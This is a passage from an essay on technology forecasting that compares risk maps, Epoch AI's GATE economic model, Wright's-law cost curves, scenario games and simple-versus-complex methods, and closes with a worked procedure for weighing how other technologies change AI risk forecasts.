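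The map's main inputs do not include energy, robotics, medicine or methods of detecting disease. A forecaster could use the map to ask how faster chips would affect the chance of catastrophe, but would have to add boxes to examine Buterin's argument about clean air and sensors. Leaving out those defences overstates the risk from the dangers they would reduce.

Later researchers made the numerical part easier. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned a 2022 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into a model whose probabilities users can change. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to convert written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into networks of probabilities in minutes instead of weeks. Meyer describes the validation as preliminary. Such a tool makes it easier to compare many authors' assumptions,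 but a faithful network will omit detection if the author never mentioned it.

### AI, computing and the economy

Economic models can handle the loops that these maps can't. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), the economy invests part of its output in chips and research, which increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the world's work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Limits on how quickly companies can add computing equipment slow this process, as do tasks that AI can't yet do. Users can change these assumptions in an online version and compare the results.

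Epoch AI reports that the model can produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of the world's yearly output going back into AI. A forecaster who held investment at today's level would miss this result.

But GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which Epoch AI acknowledges could make its estimates too conservative. The size of the error depends on whether AI speeds up that progress. If other technologies raised productivity by 1% a year regardless of AI, leaving them out would understate output by about 18% after 20 years. If AI raised their contribution to 5% a year, actual output would be more than two and a half times the forecast, and most of the error would come from ignoring AI's effect on other technologies.

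Epoch AI made this omission because many versions of the model produce unlimited growth when AI speeds up research in every field, and the method for calculating the best level of investment then stops working. Jones and Tonetti's model produced infinite incomes for a similar reason. Preventing these results would require realistic limits on energy, heat and raw materials, which are also hard to forecast.

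Other simplifications could make GATE's forecasts too high. Its tasks differ only in how much computing power AI needs to do them, so it doesn't separate desk work from physical work. In the model, better chips can automate plumbing without anyone first building a suitable robot. GATE also leaves out the supply of training data and has a single planner choose investments for the good of everyone. It is more useful for finding which assumptions change its forecasts than for predicting growth in a particular year.

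### Cost curves for energy technologies

Energy researchers have something that AI forecasters mostly lack, which is decades of data on cost and production. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. They used Wright's law, an observed pattern in which cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

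cost = starting cost × (total production / starting production)^(−*b*).

The number *b* comes from a technology's own history. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

In an invented example, a solar power system costs $100, half for panels and half for batteries. The cost of each falls by 20% every time its cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production grows eightfold for panels and 64-fold for batteries, the panels will cost $26 and the batteries $13, or $39 together. A forecaster who let only the panels improve would predict $76 and might conclude that solar power at night would still be too expensive.

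Way and colleagues compared three scenarios, each of which sets how much of every technology the world would produce and install, so the technologies' costs change together. They concluded that switching rapidly to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

Researchers had already tested the method on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. When Way and colleagues tested it on the energy technologies, they gave it the actual production figures for later years. Someone forecasting in real time would have to predict production as well, and would do worse.

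Knowing how much of a technology was produced may also have added little to past forecasts of its cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts that extended the past fall in cost, and found that their errors were highly correlated. The two methods give similar answers when production grows steadily. They differ when production suddenly speeds up or slows down, as it might if AI companies began buying huge numbers of batteries. Past data contain few such breaks, so they are a poor test of the coupling.

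The larger models that inform climate policy, which link the economy, energy and the climate, did much worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 of these models' projections for how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would give a cost almost four times the actual one.

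The models let cost and production affect each other, but to stop solar power from taking over implausibly fast, modellers limited how quickly it could spread and set minimum costs. These restrictions were guesses that largely cancelled the interaction between cost and production, and real costs repeatedly fell below the minimums. Modellers called the results projections, not forecasts, but governments still used them to plan.

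Way and colleagues' method holds the relationship between production and cost fixed. If AI designed much better batteries, costs could fall faster than the curve predicts, and the cost forecast would be too high until new data changed the estimate of *b*.

### Games and scenario scrutiny

None of these models is good at predicting how an opponent will respond, which was York's concern when he described the fallacy of the last move. In a scenario game, different people play the governments, companies or armed forces involved, so when one player gains an advantage, the others can look for ways to cancel it.

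Some evidence suggests that playing the roles works better than thinking about them. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a comparison in which role-players predicted the decisions in eight conflicts with 47% less error than experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy. In another, naval students and novices only thought about the roles and did little better than the 28% expected from guessing, while role-playing cut the error by 41%. Green carried out both studies, so independent tests would be useful. The studies concerned people's decisions, not how quickly a technology would improve.

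The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise of this kind and recommends a written version that needs no players. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests writing a concrete story in which a proposed policy succeeds and asking at each step, "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. The group found a gap in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development in its next scenario, but much of the technology for verifying compliance did not exist, so it revised an earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop that technology.

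The same question could reveal other technologies that a story holds fixed. In AI 2027's race ending, a critic might ask who would profit from selling air filters and disease sensors once robots could make them cheaply, and why nobody sold them. Kokotajlo would answer that people trusted the AI and saw no danger. That may be right, but the story would be clearer if it included this reason.

One reader objected that leaders often act on impulse, against their country's interests. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. It uses the question to find plans that work only if a major actor behaves against its own interests, and then asks for a reason to expect that. Slow organisations are a bigger problem than impulsive leaders when forecasting defences. Companies often leave known software flaws unrepaired despite having good reasons to fix them, so a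 forecaster who assumed that everyone had already acted in their own interest would expect defences earlier than they actually arrive.

In a game, whatever no player controls stays fixed unless the organisers change it. If nobody plays the vaccine makers, vaccines will probably stay as they are. Some scenarios leave out a response on purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, contains five stories built from six uncertain factors and excludes any new British government policy. Officials can test a policy by adding it to each story. Anyone who read the stories as forecasts would overestimate the harms that new policies could prevent.

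Using several scenarios also makes planners less likely to anchor on one, according to Brookings (2020), an American think tank. Anchoring means that their first estimate shapes all the later ones.

### The case for keeping forecasts simple

All these methods add detail, and there is considerable evidence that complicated forecasts are less accurate. Green and Armstrong found 32 papers that compared simple and complex methods, and the simple method was at least as accurate in 81 of the 97 comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. The pattern held for expert judgement, extending trends, causal models, and ways of combining forecasts.

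Some of the simplest methods assume that nothing will change. In one study of 15 weekly economic indicators, no-change forecasts had half the error of the most complex method tested. This supports the fixed-technology assumption. A forecaster who doesn't know whether detection will get better or worse may do best to assume it will stay the same.

Green and Armstrong call a forecast simple if the people using it can understand how it works, however many variables it has. Breaking a problem into parts and averaging many forecasts both count as simple. One of their simple methods predicted American presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables and had 48% less error than the typical model it drew on. By this definition, the attack example is simple even with detection included, but a simulation of forty events that nobody can follow is not.

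In a companion article, *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) found that including all the important variables in causal models cut error by 45% on average, based on four papers. Breaking problems into parts cut it by 35%, based on nine. They also advise leaving out unimportant or doubtful variables. Their evidence supports including a few strong couplings and leaving out the rest.

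Most of the comparisons cover short periods, from a day to a few years. Over a decade, a no-change forecast can be badly wrong for a technology that is improving fast. Solar costs fell to about a fifth of their 2010 level by 2020, so a forecast that held them fixed would have been wrong by a factor of about five. The average projection from the large climate models was wrong by a factor of almost four. A published forecast from 2010 that used the simple cost curve was far more accurate than any of those models. A simple method therefore also did better over this longer period, but unlike a no-change forecast, it let the technology improve.

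Solar power is unusual, though. Way and colleagues note that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Holding cost fixed is a good starting point for most technologies, as long as the forecaster checks for the few that have been improving quickly for years, including computer chips and batteries. AI depends heavily on chips.

Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, and other people might classify some of the methods differently. Newer evidence has also weakened their conclusion. They drew partly on the M competitions, in which researchers forecast large sets of business and economic data. By their calculation, the simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the complex ones in the first competition, 27% less in the second and only about 1% less in the third, in 2000. In the fourth, in 2018, the winner combined a simple trend method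 with a neural network and beat the organisers' simple benchmark by nearly 10%. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark. In the fifth, in 2020, machine learning methods took the top places, and the winner had over 20% less error than the best benchmark.

The complex methods that won the later forecasting competitions had a great deal of data. The fourth competition had 100,000 series, and the fifth required forecasts of only 28 days of Walmart's sales. Nobody has thousands of past cases in which AI and disease detection improved together, so the later competitions don't justify a complicated model of AI's effects over ten years. The best evidence on links between technological fields over such periods is the patent study by Pichler and colleagues, in which including these links improved forecasts on average but not for every field.

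A wrong guess about another technology can make a forecast less accurate than leaving that technology out. Suppose a forecaster in the attack example gives detection a 50% chance of arriving, independently of AI, when the true chance is 10%. The correct forecast is 10.4%. The fixed-technology forecast of 11.2% is close to that, while the forecaster's 7.2% is much too low. Holding detection fixed would be more accurate whenever the true chance was below 25%, half the chance the forecaster assumed.

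Extra detail also makes a scenario less probable, because every part has to happen. If a scenario has 20 details and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance. Yet a detailed scenario often seems more likely, because it is easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk in its own scenarios.

Assuming that a technology stays the same also adds a detail to a scenario. In the version of the attack example where AI makes better detection more likely, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives, made up of a 40% chance that it arrives with better detection and a 10% chance that it arrives without it. A story with capable AI and today's detection is shorter than one that explains how detection improved, but it is only a quarter as likely. A forecaster can avoid choosing between the stories by giving each a probability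 and averaging their outcomes using those weights, as in cross-impact analysis.

### A procedure

A forecaster can get most of the benefit of these methods with a short list and a spreadsheet:

1. Write down the question and the date, and make the forecast with all other technologies at today's level.
2. List the inputs, complements, substitutes and countermeasures that could change the answer.
3. Estimate the chance that each will be in wide use by that date and how much it would change the answer. Recalculate the forecast with only that technology allowed to change.
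4. Keep the few technologies that make a large difference.
5. Estimate how AI would change the chances of those few, and whether they affect each other.
6. Report the forecast with each of them fixed and with each of them moving.

The table applies the first three steps to the attack example, with invented figures for three more technologies. AI still has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Technology allowed to change | Chance of wide use | Effect on the odds of an attack | Forecast |
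| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 11.2% |
| Detection | 50% | Divided by 4 | 7.2% |
| Automated laboratories | 30% | Multiplied by 3 | 15.7% |
| Cheaper DNA synthesis | 60% | Multiplied by 1.1 | 11.8% |
| Faster vaccines | 5% | Divided by 2 | 10.9% |

Detection and laboratories each change the forecast by about four points, while DNA synthesis and vaccines each change it by less than one. The forecaster can drop the latter two after checking that they don't matter much more in combination. Complements can look unimportant when only one of them changes, as electric cars do on a grid that still runs on coal.

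For the fifth step, suppose that detection has an 80% chance of arriving with AI and 20% without it, as before. Laboratories have a 50% chance of automating with AI and 10% without it, which keeps their overall chance at 30%. Apart from AI's influence on both, the two technologies arrive independently. There are now eight cases to add up, which gives these forecasts:

| | Laboratories fixed | Laboratories may automate |
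| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection fixed | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Detection may improve | 5.9% | 9.0% |

Publishing all four figures lets readers who disagree about one technology find the forecast that fits their view. If the forecaster also publishes the separate probabilities, anyone can check later whether the forecaster was wrong about AI, detection or laboratories.

The 11.2% and 9.0% figures are close because better detection lowers the risk while laboratory automation raises it. A forecaster who published only these two figures would give the impression that other technologies hardly matter. A government that expects laboratories to automate but has cut its detection budget should plan for a risk nearer 17%.
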